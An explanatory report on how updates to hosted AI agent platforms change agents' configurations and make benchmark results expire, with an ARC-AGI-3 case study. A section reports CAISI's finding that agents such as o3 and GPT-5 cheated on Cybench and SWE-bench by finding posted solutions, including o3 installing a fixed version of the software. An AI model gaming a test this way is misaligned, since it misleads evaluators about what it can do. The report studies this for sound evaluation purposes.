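# How updates to hosted AI agent platforms change what agents can do and make evaluation results go out of date

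## What a hosted agent is made of, and what it means for a result to expire

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions, such as running a program or editing a file, and using the result of each action to choose the next. A hosted agent platform, such as ChatGPT, is a service whose provider runs and maintains the software around the model. The provider can change the agent without the user doing anything, and the large providers do this many times a year, often without changing the product's name.

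Evaluators test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark result describes the agent as it was during the test. People mostly use the result later, to choose a product or judge whether a system is safe enough for some job, and by then the provider may have replaced part of the agent. How much this matters depends on which part changed.

### One request, followed through an agent

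*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when a programmer asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

The request goes to the harness (sometimes called a scaffold), the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory and runs its loop of actions. The harness and OpenAI's server together build a prompt, the full text that the model will process. The prompt contains a system message, a list of tools, general instructions, a description of what the agent may access, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. The programmer's request comes last.

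A tool is a function the model can call to act. Codex's own tools include ones for running shell commands, keeping a plan and searching the web. Users can add more through MCP, a common standard for connecting outside tools to models. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call. For the README request, it calls a tool to print the file's contents. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. It also sends back the model's private reasoning from the previous step, in encrypted form. Where a platform makes this a setting, it is called retained reasoning. The loop may run hundreds of times before the model produces a message for the user, which in this example says that the diagram is in place.

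The agent runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Permissions determine which folders it may write to, whether it can access the network and when it must ask the user first. In Codex, the sandbox covers only the harness's own shell tool. Tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits, so connecting one can expand what the agent can do even if the sandbox doesn't change.

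Every step also lengthens the prompt, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the session grows past a threshold, the harness replaces the earlier part with something shorter, which is called compaction. In early versions of Codex, the user had to request compaction. It now happens automatically, so on a long task, what the agent retains from its first hour depends on software that the user never sees working.

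Bolin's harness runs on the programmer's own machine. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) presents a hosted version, in which OpenAI runs the same harness on its servers and commits to improving it over time. The developer sends a task, a model name, a list of tools and a choice of environment. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, a developer can set the environment to "none", which removes the built-in shell and file-editing tools. The README request would still reach the same model through the same harness, but the agent would have no file to edit unless the developer had supplied their own tools. An evaluator who tested the agent this way would correctly record a failure but learn very little about the model.

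The exact combination of model version, harness version, tools, settings and permissions is the agent's configuration.

### How a change reaches the user

The simplest change is when a provider puts a new model under an existing name. An alias is a name that the provider may point to a different model, while a snapshot is a version that the provider commits not to change. OpenAI's *Changelog* records releases or updates of the alias `chat-latest`, which points to a model in use in ChatGPT at the time, on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. A developer who sent that alias the same question every week through the summer may have queried four different models.

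The same alias can also refer to different models on different platforms at the same time. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accepts short names such as `opus` and `sonnet`. Anthropic's *Model configuration* lists `sonnet` as Sonnet 5.5 for people connecting to Anthropic directly, Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's platform on Amazon Web Services, and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock. An earlier copy of the page listed Sonnet 4.6 for direct connections. The model can even change partway through a piece of work, since a user who has chosen `haiku` and saved a session on Haiku 4.5 will resume it on Haiku 5.5.

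The form of a model ID doesn't reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated version of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed snapshot. A snapshot's weights, the numbers that training produced, stay the same, but Anthropic may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic around them, and it acknowledges that this occasionally shifts behaviour a little. Providers also retire snapshots. A developer's forum post, *Clarification needed*, quotes an OpenAI notice that four dated GPT-5 models will shut down on 10 December 2026.

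Providers make other changes on their servers without changing the model's name. On 13 March 2026, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed a bug in how the model took in images. It told developers that some uses might improve and that they didn't need to do anything. Anyone who tested GPT-5.4 on images in its first week had therefore used a slightly different system. In February, the company had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights, which could affect results on a test with a time limit. Default settings also belong in this category. GPT-5.5 was released in April with its reasoning effort (roughly, how much the model reasons before it answers) set to "medium" by default, and that setting applies to every request that doesn't specify one.

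Claude Code's harness runs on the user's computer, but it changes much as a hosted one does. According to Anthropic's setup guide, it checks for new versions, installs them in the background and switches to them at the next start. Users can turn off automatic updates or follow a "stable" channel that runs about a week behind. The installed version also determines which model an alias selects. For example, `opus` switched to Opus 5.5 with version 2.1.280. Two users on different channels can therefore select `opus` at the same time and get different models, as well as different versions of the harness.

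Staged rollouts produce the same split without anyone choosing it. On 16 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT's GPT-6 Pro model became better at using tools and gained the ability to run several agents in parallel on parts of a task. The name did not change, and the update was "rolling out" to eligible subscribers, so during the rollout only some of them had a GPT-6 Pro that could divide up a task this way.

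A platform can have an ability that most of the agents running on it lack, because some features are off until someone turns them on and others are limited to certain regions. In September OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that have their own cloud computer and keep working between conversations, but left them off by default for Enterprise customers. Users had to install a plugin before Codex could operate a Windows computer, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* describe, and at launch the feature was unavailable in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

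### What a score depends on

All this makes a benchmark score a function of four things:

score = f(C, T, M, t)

C is the configuration, T is the set of tasks, M is the scoring method and t is the date. A published claim that "agent X scores 60%" usually includes a product name, which only loosely identifies C, and omits T, M and t.

The parts of an agent other than the model can also have a large effect on its score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, by up to 11%, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15%. Even the connection to the model can matter. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on one agent benchmark between its own programming interface and the industry's standard one.

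The task set can also vary. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the test infrastructure. A model that scored 60% on those 477 could have scored anywhere from about 57% to 62% on the full set, depending on how it would have done on the other 23. As for M, some benchmarks use a second language model to mark the answers or play a customer, and the choice of that model can shift the result noticeably.

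The date adds information even when C, T and M are recorded. Nobody outside the company can record all of C on a hosted platform, because the router and the classifiers are invisible to them. Some tasks also send the agent to the live web, which changes independently of the platform.

Run-to-run noise is the variation in score between repeated runs of one configuration on the same tasks with the same marking. It comes largely from the random sampling a language model uses to produce text, and running more tasks or more repeats reduces its effect on the average score. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 science questions, and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a difference of about a dozen questions. Repeated runs with nothing changed varied over a similar range, so the prompts may not have caused the difference.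 Similarly, an update that appears to add three points to a score on a test of this size may have had no effect.

### What expires, and when

"Agent X scores 60%" can mean that a particular configuration solved 60% of a particular set of tasks on a particular day. This is a record of a past event, so it does not expire. Someone may later find a fault in the marking that shows the record was wrong. An update cannot make it false, though it can make it impossible to check. For example, once OpenAI shuts down the dated GPT-5 models, nobody will be able to repeat tests of them through its service.

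Most readers take the sentence to mean that if they open X today, they will get an agent that solves 60% of such tasks. That claim about the product can expire when the product changes by any of the routes above, often with no visible sign. In a staged rollout, it expires for some customers before others. The claim can also remain true after an update if the part that changed doesn't affect those tasks, but confirming this requires another test.

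Safety evaluators often need a stronger claim about the most that agents on a platform can do. This claim expires as soon as a relevant feature, such as code execution, becomes available, even if nobody has turned it on. For example, when a company's administrators left dots off in September 2026, its staff could do the same things with ChatGPT as before. A product claim about their agents therefore still held, but a claim about the most that any Enterprise customer could get a ChatGPT agent to do was out of date.

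Claims about the most an agent can do are also the hardest to establish, because a low score may only mean that the evaluator set the agent up badly. Epoch AI considers a plain standardised harness usually good enough for comparing models. To find out what the best systems can do, it recommends leading products such as Claude Code, which their makers keep changing, and accepts that the results will be harder to reproduce.

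Out-of-date results vary in how much damage they do. Sometimes only the score changes, which is harmless if the reader wanted a rough idea but serious if a decision depended on the agent staying below some threshold.

The ranking of models can also change. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) moved seven agent benchmarks into one common harness, kept each benchmark's own criteria for success, and compared the results with the originally reported scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 26.6 points on a set of database tasks, largely, it seems, because the original harness had often failed to parse its output. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost between 11 and 36 points across three sets of customer-service tasks. On the retail part of the τ-bench benchmark, GPT-4o had originally led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0%, but in the common harness it trailed by 28.7% to 55.7%.

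These models are old. The common harness also replaced prompts, tool formats and control logic at once, so we cannot attribute the reversal to any one of them. I doubt that GPT-3.5-Turbo is the better shop assistant.

The reversal shows that a ranking of agents compares whole configurations, and that changing the harness alone can reverse the order. It is not good evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo is the better shop assistant.

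In the worst case, a test stops measuring what it was designed to measure. An agent with web access may find the benchmark's answers, or a site that has copied some of the problems, and Epoch AI points out that evaluators who allow searching have to keep extending a list of blocked sites. An update that switches on web search can therefore invalidate a test that was valid the day before, and the higher score looks like progress. Zhu and colleagues observe that the live web can also lower a score, because when a page the agent needed has disappeared, the result is counted as the model's failure. They propose replacing the live web with stored copies of pages. Scores on the stored copies differed substantially from scores on the live web, though they caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of changes to the web.

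Rerunning a test will correct a score that has changed, and rerunning it on every agent will correct a ranking. But if an agent is looking up the answers, rerunning the test only gives a more precise measure of how well it looks them up.

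## Platforms that added code execution, web access and deployment

Between July and November 2026, Snowflake, Google and OpenAI added capabilities to their hosted agents. Some reached every existing agent on the day of release, while others had no effect until a developer changed a setting.

Hosted agents have been able to run code since 2023, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a code interpreter, a sandbox where the model could run Python on files the user uploaded. That November OpenAI offered the same ability to developers through its Assistants API, which it shut down on 26 August 2026, according to its changelog. In 2025 providers moved from a single Python tool towards a whole computer. ChatGPT agent, released that July, had a browser and a terminal, and Anthropic's hosted sandbox began to run shell commands as well as Python. The example code in Agno's developer guide *Code Execution Tool* includes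 a date in the name of Anthropic's tool, `code_execution_20250825`, so each request specifies a version. Snowflake's equivalent, `code_execution`, has no date in its name.

### Snowflake's code tool and coding agent

Snowflake runs a cloud service for storing and analysing company data, and its Cortex Agents answer questions about that data. Snowflake's *Cortex Agents (General availability)* (2025) describes the agents as of November 2025. An agent could plan, split a question into parts and use two built-in tools, one for querying tables and one for searching documents. It had no built-in way to write and run a simulation.

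Snowflake's *Cortex Agent code execution tool (Preview)* (2026) describes a tool, available from 20 August 2026, that lets an agent write Python and run it in a sandbox with common libraries for statistics and charts. The sandbox cannot query the customer's data, so the agent runs any queries outside it in SQL, the standard database language, and passes the results in.

Existing agents did not get the code execution tool automatically. Someone with permission to modify an agent had to add the tool to its specification, the file that lists the agent's tools and settings. New agents created through the web interface have the tool on by default, according to Snowflake's *Cortex Agent code execution tool*. A company could therefore have two agents with the same instructions, one created before this default and one after, and only the newer one could run code.

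Some runs can't use the code tool even when the specification lists it. When a stored procedure (a small program inside the database) runs with its owner's privileges instead of the caller's and calls the agent, Snowflake removes the code tool from the request, creates no sandbox and puts a warning in the response. An evaluator who automated a test this way and missed the warning would be testing an agent that couldn't run code.

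Six days later Snowflake released a larger package, described in *Cortex Agents Coding Agent (General availability)* (2026). A single tool type, `code_toolset_all`, gives an agent a shell, tools for reading and editing files, web search, database queries and skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a particular kind of job. Until then, developers who wanted all this in their own application had to build or host the agent loop themselves. The release let them add it with one entry in the agent's specification, and agents without that entry did not change.

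Developers who add the entry also accept tools that don't exist yet. Snowflake's *Coding Agent* states that new tools in the sandbox will be available to existing requests without any change by the developer. The sandbox also includes Snowflake's own skills unless the developer disables them by name, which is hard to do in advance.

The model can change in the same way. The first examples in the documentation set it to `auto`, which lets Snowflake choose the best model available to the account. Snowflake's *All release notes* lists Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra as generally available on the platform from 6 November. An agent on `auto` may have switched to one of them that day. Developers can prevent this by pinning the model to a specific version.

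Since 28 October, developers have also been able to set the coding agent's reasoning effort. If a model doesn't support the requested level, Snowflake sends the highest level below it that the model accepts. For example, a request for "xhigh" effort on Claude Opus 4.6 goes through as "high". In that case, an evaluator who copied the requested level into the test record would record a level the model never used.

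Changes can also come from inside the customer's own company. Snowflake's *Cortex Extension references in agent skills (General availability)* (2026) describes how an agent can refer to a shared package of skills instead of listing each one. Any update to the package applies to every agent that refers to it, so a colleague who edits the package may change agents they don't know about.

An agent can also succeed at longer tasks because it has more time. An ordinary request to the coding agent times out after 15 minutes. Snowflake's *Cortex Agents asynchronous API (General availability)* (2026), released on 30 August, lets developers start background runs that can last up to six hours. A task that takes the agent forty minutes will fail as an ordinary request but may succeed as a background run with the same model and tools.

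Many platform updates don't affect test results. Snowflake's *Cortex Code in Snowsight changelog* lists two updates from consecutive days in April 2026, a change to how users approve database commands and a browser icon that shows when the agent is working. Only the approval change could affect a score.

### Google's managed agents

Google opened its agent platform to developers through the Gemini API in May 2026. Google's *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API* describes an agent that could already browse the web, and run code and manage files in a Linux sandbox, so the July updates did not add these abilities.

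*Expanding Managed Agents in Gemini API* (Schmid and Cocirio, 2026) announced the first batch of updates on 7 July. Until then, a developer had to keep a connection open while the agent worked, and needed custom software to connect the agent to a private database. After the update, the agent could work in the background, connect directly to remote MCP servers, and call functions that run on the developer's own systems. Developers have to add something to their requests to use each of these features, so an agent stayed the same unless its developer changed the request.

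Three weeks later, on 28 July, *Gemini API Managed Agents* (Schmid and Cocirio, 2026) announced that Google's agent `antigravity-preview-05-2026` now ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash by default. Developers who had not chosen a model would get the new one on their next request, without changing their code. The agent's name stayed the same, although it contains a date and looks like the name of a snapshot. From the same day, developers could pin the model by selecting it themselves.

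The July update also introduced hooks, which are scripts that the developer writes and the platform runs before or after the agent uses a tool. A hook can block an action and pass the reason to the model, which can then try something else. OffDeal, an investment bank, uses a hook to check company logos in its presentations. When its agent writes a list of companies, the hook finds candidate logos, checks each one, and publishes a list of the images allowed in the presentation. OffDeal's founder says this was impossible on Google's platform before, because the sandbox is remote and the bank's checking code had nowhere to run. He gives no error rates. If the presentations did improve, the improvement came partly from OffDeal's script, so a test of Google's agent without the script would not predict their quality.

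Developers can now cap how many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) an agent may use on a task. When the agent reaches the cap, it pauses with the status "incomplete", and the developer can resume it with a new budget. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether a paused run counts as a failure. Two evaluators who decide differently could report different scores from identical runs.

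Google also sells a separate agent platform for companies. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that sandboxes for shell commands and for operating a computer became generally available on that platform on 9 September. A reader who confused it with the Gemini API would date the API's Linux sandbox about four months too late.

### OpenAI's Agents API and what its versions cover

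Developers could build similar agents with OpenAI's software before the company offered to host them. In April, OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced a package that lets an agent inspect files, run commands and edit code in a sandbox. The developer installs this package and chooses when to update it. Even the smallest kind of release may contain new features, according to OpenAI's *Release process/changelog*, so a developer who wants an unchanged harness has to pin the exact version.

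OpenAI took over this job with the Agents API, which it released as a public beta on 10 September 2026. When developers create a session, they choose whether the agent has a sandbox, web search or subagents, which are further agents that take on parts of a task. The service had no existing agents to inherit these features.

OpenAI promises "versioned access to these capabilities with each model launch", but its documentation doesn't describe a way for developers to stay on one version of the harness. In the examples in OpenAI's guide to sessions, requests carry the label `agents=v1`. This appears to identify the version of the programming interface, which can stay the same while the software behind it changes. Developers can also choose the model by name.

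A developer can also save an agent for reuse. OpenAI's *Agents*, the technical reference for these saved agents, lists thirteen fields, including the model, tools, reasoning settings and date of the last update, but none identifies the version of the harness. One field holds the developer's instructions. OpenAI adds these to its own default instructions, which also have no version field. A developer's edits to a saved agent apply only to new sessions, but this rule doesn't cover OpenAI's changes to the harness.

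The harness is open source, so anyone can read its code and see how it changes. But a saved agent doesn't show which release of the harness it runs on. OpenAI's promise may mean only that each new model comes with harness features designed for it, and that developers get those features when they switch to that model.

Other companies also use "version" for the customer's part of the configuration. Developers who use Anthropic's managed agents can request an agent by version number, and get the latest version if they leave the number out. Snowflake's *Your Agents Are in Production. Now What?* describes an interface for comparing agent configurations and returning to an earlier one. These features help a developer undo a colleague's edit, but not a change that the provider made to its own software.

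OpenAI's changelog shows how quickly the hosted service moved in its first two months.

| Date in 2026 | Change to the Agents API | Effect on existing agents |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Agents can work in a browser that OpenAI hosts | The developer's application must handle sign-in and approve websites |
| 16 October | OpenAI's sandboxes include software and skills for making spreadsheets, presentations and Word documents | Agents in OpenAI's sandboxes get them without a separate setting |
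| 23 October | Agents can run tasks on a schedule | The developer must create a schedule or let the agent create its own |
| 30 October | Compaction runs in the background | On by default, and developers can turn it off |
| 30 October | Developers can change the tools in a session that has already started | None until the developer sends a new list of tools |
| 30 October | A second model can approve or refuse the agent's requests for permission | None until the developer selects it for a session |
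| 30 October | The model can receive regular reminders of the time | Off by default |

Before 16 October, an agent in OpenAI's sandbox could try to make a spreadsheet by writing its own code. Afterwards, it had ready-made instructions and software for the job. Results from an early October test of office work were therefore out of date for agents in OpenAI's sandboxes, but not necessarily for the same agents in a developer's own sandbox.

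The compaction change also arrived without a new model name, so choosing a model does not keep the whole harness constant. Since the same day, the configuration can change during a session, because new function tools and MCP servers take effect at the model's next step. An evaluator who records the tools only at the start of a session could miss the change.

Providers sometimes warn that evaluation results may be wrong. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September and three days later fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It recommended that anyone using images rerun their evaluations, which it had not done after the image fix in March.

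The list of changes is long, but there is little evidence that the hosted harness makes agents better. On OpenAI's announcement page, the chief technology officer of Ciridae, a customer, says that the company's evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 with the Agents API. The claim is unchecked, and OpenAI, which sells the API, chose to publish it. The page omits what the evaluation measured, how many tasks it had, and whether the model changed at the same time. If the score is the share of tasks that the agent completed, then with 50 tasks in each test, a gap of 14 points is about 1.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so luck could plausibly explain it. With 500 tasks in each test, the gap would be more than five times the standard error. Even then, the result would only compare the Agents API with Ciridae's old setup and might not apply to other companies'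 setups.

### Why running code changes results

The most direct benefit of a code tool is exact calculation. A language model can write its method as a program and have the computer do the arithmetic. Otherwise, it generates digits the same way it generates words, and can make a mistake in a long calculation even when it has described the method correctly.

Agno's guide uses the example of finding the mean and standard deviation of the numbers from 1 to 10. The mean is 5.5. The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the numbers are, is about 2.87 if the ten numbers are the whole population and about 3.03 if they are a sample. A program can calculate either value exactly, but the model still has to choose the right formula, and the answer will be wrong if it doesn't.

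Code execution helps an agent more if it previously had no way to calculate. Snowflake's agents could already query a database, which adds and averages numbers exactly, so the new tool matters more for simulations, charts and other work that is awkward in SQL.

Running code also lets an agent check its work. It can run a program, read any error messages, correct the code and try again, instead of submitting the program untested. Suppose each attempt has a 50% chance of working and the agent can always recognise a program that works. With three independent attempts, its chance of success is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Real agents will usually gain less, because they may repeat the same misunderstanding in every attempt, and a program can run without errors and still give the wrong answer.

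Some files, such as a table with two million rows, are also too large to fit into a model's prompt. A short program can go through every row and print the three numbers needed to answer a question. OpenAI's harness also lets an agent filter and combine the results of other tools in code, so that only the relevant part enters the model's context.

An agent that can run code can build tools it wasn't given. If it receives a file in an unusual format, it can write a converter or install a package that reads the format. Google's managed agents can install packages in their sandbox. In Snowflake's code tool, the owner must first grant access to PyPI, the public library of Python packages, and Snowflake warns that this lets the agent retrieve anything published there. When an agent can run code and install packages, an evaluator can't work out everything it can do from its list of tools alone.

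Snowflake's code tool saves an agent's files in the user's workspace, where they remain after the sandbox has gone. The agent can save time by reusing a script from an earlier session. But if an evaluator repeats a test from the same account without clearing the workspace, the agent may find its earlier work and start the second run with an advantage. The runs would then not be independent, and averaging them would not reduce noise in the usual way.

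Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 30 of which need computation. Without a code tool, an agent solves 6 of those 30 and 42 of the other 70, so it scores 48%. If the platform adds a code tool and the agent then solves 24 of the 30 computational tasks, its score rises to 66% with nothing else changed.

change in score = share of tasks affected × change in success on them = 0.30 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.18

The score has risen by 18 percentage points even though the model hasn't changed. Someone who saw only the two totals might easily conclude that the provider had released a much better model.

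The 18-point gain depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the tool. If only 5 of the 100 tasks needed computation, the same tool would add 3 points, which could be too small to distinguish from random variation. If 80 did, it would add 48. The agent also has to use the tool. In Snowflake's system, the agent decides for each question whether to run code, and if it did so on only half of the 30 tasks, the gain would be 9 points. If the agent also wasted time on code in the other 70 tasks, the tool could lower its score there. A fall in success from 60% to 55% on those tasks would reduce the original 18-point gain to 14.5.

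A default permission setting could hide the entire gain. Snowflake's coding agent asks for approval before it uses a tool that can change something. When a developer calls the agent from SQL, nobody can answer the request, so the call ends without running the tool. In an automated test with this setting, the score might stay at 48% and the evaluator might conclude that the new tool was useless.

### From files to published software

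Deployment can mean making an agent available to users, which doesn't by itself give the agent any new ability. It can also mean that an agent puts a program it has written where other people can use it. Without this ability, an agent can still write an entire application, but a person has to put it online. If the agent can deploy the application itself, it can also test it in real conditions and repair it, and the application can keep running after the agent has finished. Letting the agent deploy software also removes a point at which a person would normally have looked at the code.

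OpenAI's changelog up to 5 November 2026 lists no update that lets agents in the Agents API host an application. Two Snowflake updates that autumn came closer, but neither clearly lets an agent put a new application online by itself.

On 28 October Snowflake let developers connect more kinds of files to the coding agent's sandbox, including the files of Streamlit apps, which are small web applications written in Python. The agent can write to these files unless the developer makes them read-only, and it gets the app's "live" version by default, according to Snowflake's documentation. A developer can therefore let an agent edit an existing app's code, although Snowflake doesn't document whether the app's users see an edit immediately. The agent could not create a new app with the toolset's SQL tool, which can only read from the database and write to file storage. Developers can connect other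 agents' files in the same way, so one agent could edit another's files and possibly change a configuration that someone else had tested.

A week later Snowflake added HTML reports, which are web pages that an agent with code execution can generate. The user can publish a report to colleagues, who can open it without access to the underlying data. According to Snowflake, they receive a snapshot of the content. A report is therefore closer to a document than to a running service. Switching on code execution can also have later effects, because an owner who did so in August had already met the condition for generating these reports in November.

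An agent may be able to deploy software through an outside service even if its own platform offers no hosting. For example, if a developer connects it to a web hosting company's MCP server, the agent can use whatever publishing functions that server provides. Google's agents could first connect to such servers on 7 July. If a developer gave one of them the ability to publish this way, the change would not appear in Google's changelog.

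Schedules give agents another way to have effects after a session ends. Google introduced them on 28 July and OpenAI on 23 October, and OpenAI's version can let an agent schedule its own follow-up work. Each scheduled run of a Google agent uses the same sandbox, so it can use files from the previous run. An agent with a schedule could check a web page every morning and update a report. This would look to its user much like a small piece of deployed software, even though the agent had published nothing. A test that stops at the agent's first answer would miss the later runs.

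### When an agent finds the answers online

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, examined records of its own agent tests and published the results in late 2025. It used a language model to search the records for cheating, and people then checked the successful cases the model flagged.

Two of the benchmarks used problems whose solutions were already public. Cybench consists of security puzzles from past competitions, and competitors had posted solutions to many of them online. SWE-bench Verified uses bugs in real software that programmers have since fixed. In a few cases, agents found a posted solution or a fixed version of the software and used it to solve the task.

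| Benchmark | Tasks | Solutions found online | Models with no cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 | Opus 4, Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 3.6, Sonnet 3.5, o4-mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek R1-0528, QwQ |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | o3: 2 | GPT-5, Opus 4, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1-0528 |

On SWE-bench Verified, each model tried each task once, so o3's two cases of cheating could have raised its score by at most 0.4 percentage points. The effect on Cybench could have been larger, because three tasks out of 40 would be worth 7.5 points. But CAISI ran some models more often than others on Cybench, so the counts do not convert directly into scores or show which model cheats most often. CAISI also warns that its search may have missed cases.

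The models are also old. CAISI notes that GPT-5 and o3 were more recent and more capable than the others, and that GPT-5 succeeded more often than o3 on Cybench. This would be expected if better agents are also better at finding answers, but four cases are too few to establish a trend, and little can be inferred from them about the rate among agents in late 2026. CAISI also reports that agents tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded, though many of these attempts, such as guessing the answer, did not involve the web.

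An agent should get credit for looking things up, as programmers do, when the user would have the same information. If someone asks for today's exchange rate, the agent should search the web. But a programmer with a new fault in their software cannot download the repair, because nobody has written it yet, so an agent shouldn't get credit for finding the repair online during a test. CAISI makes this distinction. It counts a solution as contaminated when the agent used information that would not be available in the situation the test is supposed to represent, even if the same kind of search is useful in the product.

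Removing the search tool doesn't always stop agents from finding the answers online. The agents in CAISI's examples reached them by running code. CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install the software the tasks required. One method o3 used was to install the newest version of the program it was supposed to repair and read the solution there. An agent on Snowflake could do the same without web search if its owner had enabled the code tool and opened access to PyPI. An update that appears to add only calculation can therefore also give an agent access to the answers, depending on what its sandbox can reach.

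The settings that control an agent's network access may be outside the agent's specification. Snowflake's *Cloud Agents* describes an account-wide setting that stops the sandbox of its browser-based coding agent from contacting anything outside Snowflake. By default, the sandbox can reach an approved list of package sources, and only an account administrator can change the setting. Two companies could therefore run the same test on the same agent and get different scores because their administrators chose different settings.

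Suppose the agent in the invented test above also gained web access and found published answers to 5 tasks it would otherwise have failed. Its score would rise to 71%, but the evaluator would have to read the record of the agent's actions to learn that 18 points of the increase came from the code tool and 5 from copying. On a private set of new tasks, the agent would lose the 5 points from copying but might well keep the other 18.

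## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two settings, very different scores

A platform can also change an agent's results by changing how much the agent remembers, without adding any tools. Some of the largest measured effects come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. In July, OpenAI tested its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the games with two memory settings off and then on. In September, ARC Prize ran a similar comparison on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra.

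### How the games work

Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Each turn, the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and the grid changes. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In one maze game, stepping on a switch changes an icon on the far side of the screen, and the player has to notice this and work out why it matters. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced, so a player who has forgotten level 1 will struggle with level 4.

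ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered using it only if at least two of them completed it. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on the 55 semi-private games and keeps the remaining 55 for a competition.

The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, taken from one of the better human players:

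level score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that takes 20 actions on a level where the human took 10 scores 25% on that level. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels score nothing, and the total for a game can't exceed 100%. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can reason at any length without losing points. But any moves it makes to rediscover something it has forgotten do count toward its score.

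### What the model sees at move 200

ARC Prize describes its official test as using no harness, although some software must show the model the grid and carry out its moves. This software gave every model the same short instructions: reply with an action, and the whole reply will carry over to the next turn. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

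A grid has 4,096 cells. If each cell takes one character, 175,000 characters hold about 42 grids. At move 200, the model's input would therefore go back to about move 158, or to a later move if some moves produced animations, which consist of several grids. The input also included the brief notes in the model's replies to those moves, but not the reasoning behind them. Anything the model had learned earlier was lost unless it had copied that information from one reply to the next.

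With retained reasoning, if a model pressed a key at move 190 to test whether a block would stop at a wall, its reasoning for that move is still in its context at move 200. OpenAI set the compaction limit at 175,000 tokens, or about 175,000 characters of grid text, because its models use about one token per character for this kind of text. By move 200, the harness would have compacted the history about four times, and the model's context would contain a summary of most of the game so far, followed by the latest moves in full. A discovery from move 20 can still be lost if the summary leaves it out, but the model no longer has to repeat it in every reply to keep it.

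Like the official harness, the Duck, an open-source agent that won ARC Prize's first milestone prize of 2026, drops old messages. The Duck does this so that it can play indefinitely. But it also plays by writing Python and can store information in variables, which the official harness doesn't allow.

Before OpenAI's experiment, ARC Prize had blamed the models for their poor results. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, it examined 160 replays and reasoning records from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In a game based on mirror images, GPT-5.5 recognised the mirror effect but kept returning to other ideas, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize concluded that the model had trouble reducing its observations to one theory. OpenAI saw similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed much of it to the harness. This is plausible, since a model that has to reinterpret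 the game at every move will probably change its mind a lot. The explanation is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which tended to stick to a wrong theory.

### OpenAI's experiment

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. With the second setup, the model used about one sixth as many output tokens, largely because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

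The squared scoring exaggerates the improvement in play. If Sol had completed the same levels both times, using 41% fewer actions would have raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. In practice, it also completed more levels in at least one game.

OpenAI doesn't give a score for either setting alone, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also reports only one score for each harness and doesn't say how much scores would vary between runs. But a 25-point gap is hard to attribute to chance, because across 25 games it is equivalent to more than six games going from no credit to full credit.

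Five days earlier, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2%. OpenAI's score came from different games and a different harness, though The Decoder reported it under the headline *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% |
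| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.2% |

Opus 5 leads by 22 points on the only set and harness that both models share in this table. Its lead might be larger at "max" reasoning effort, but according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), there was only time to test it at "high".

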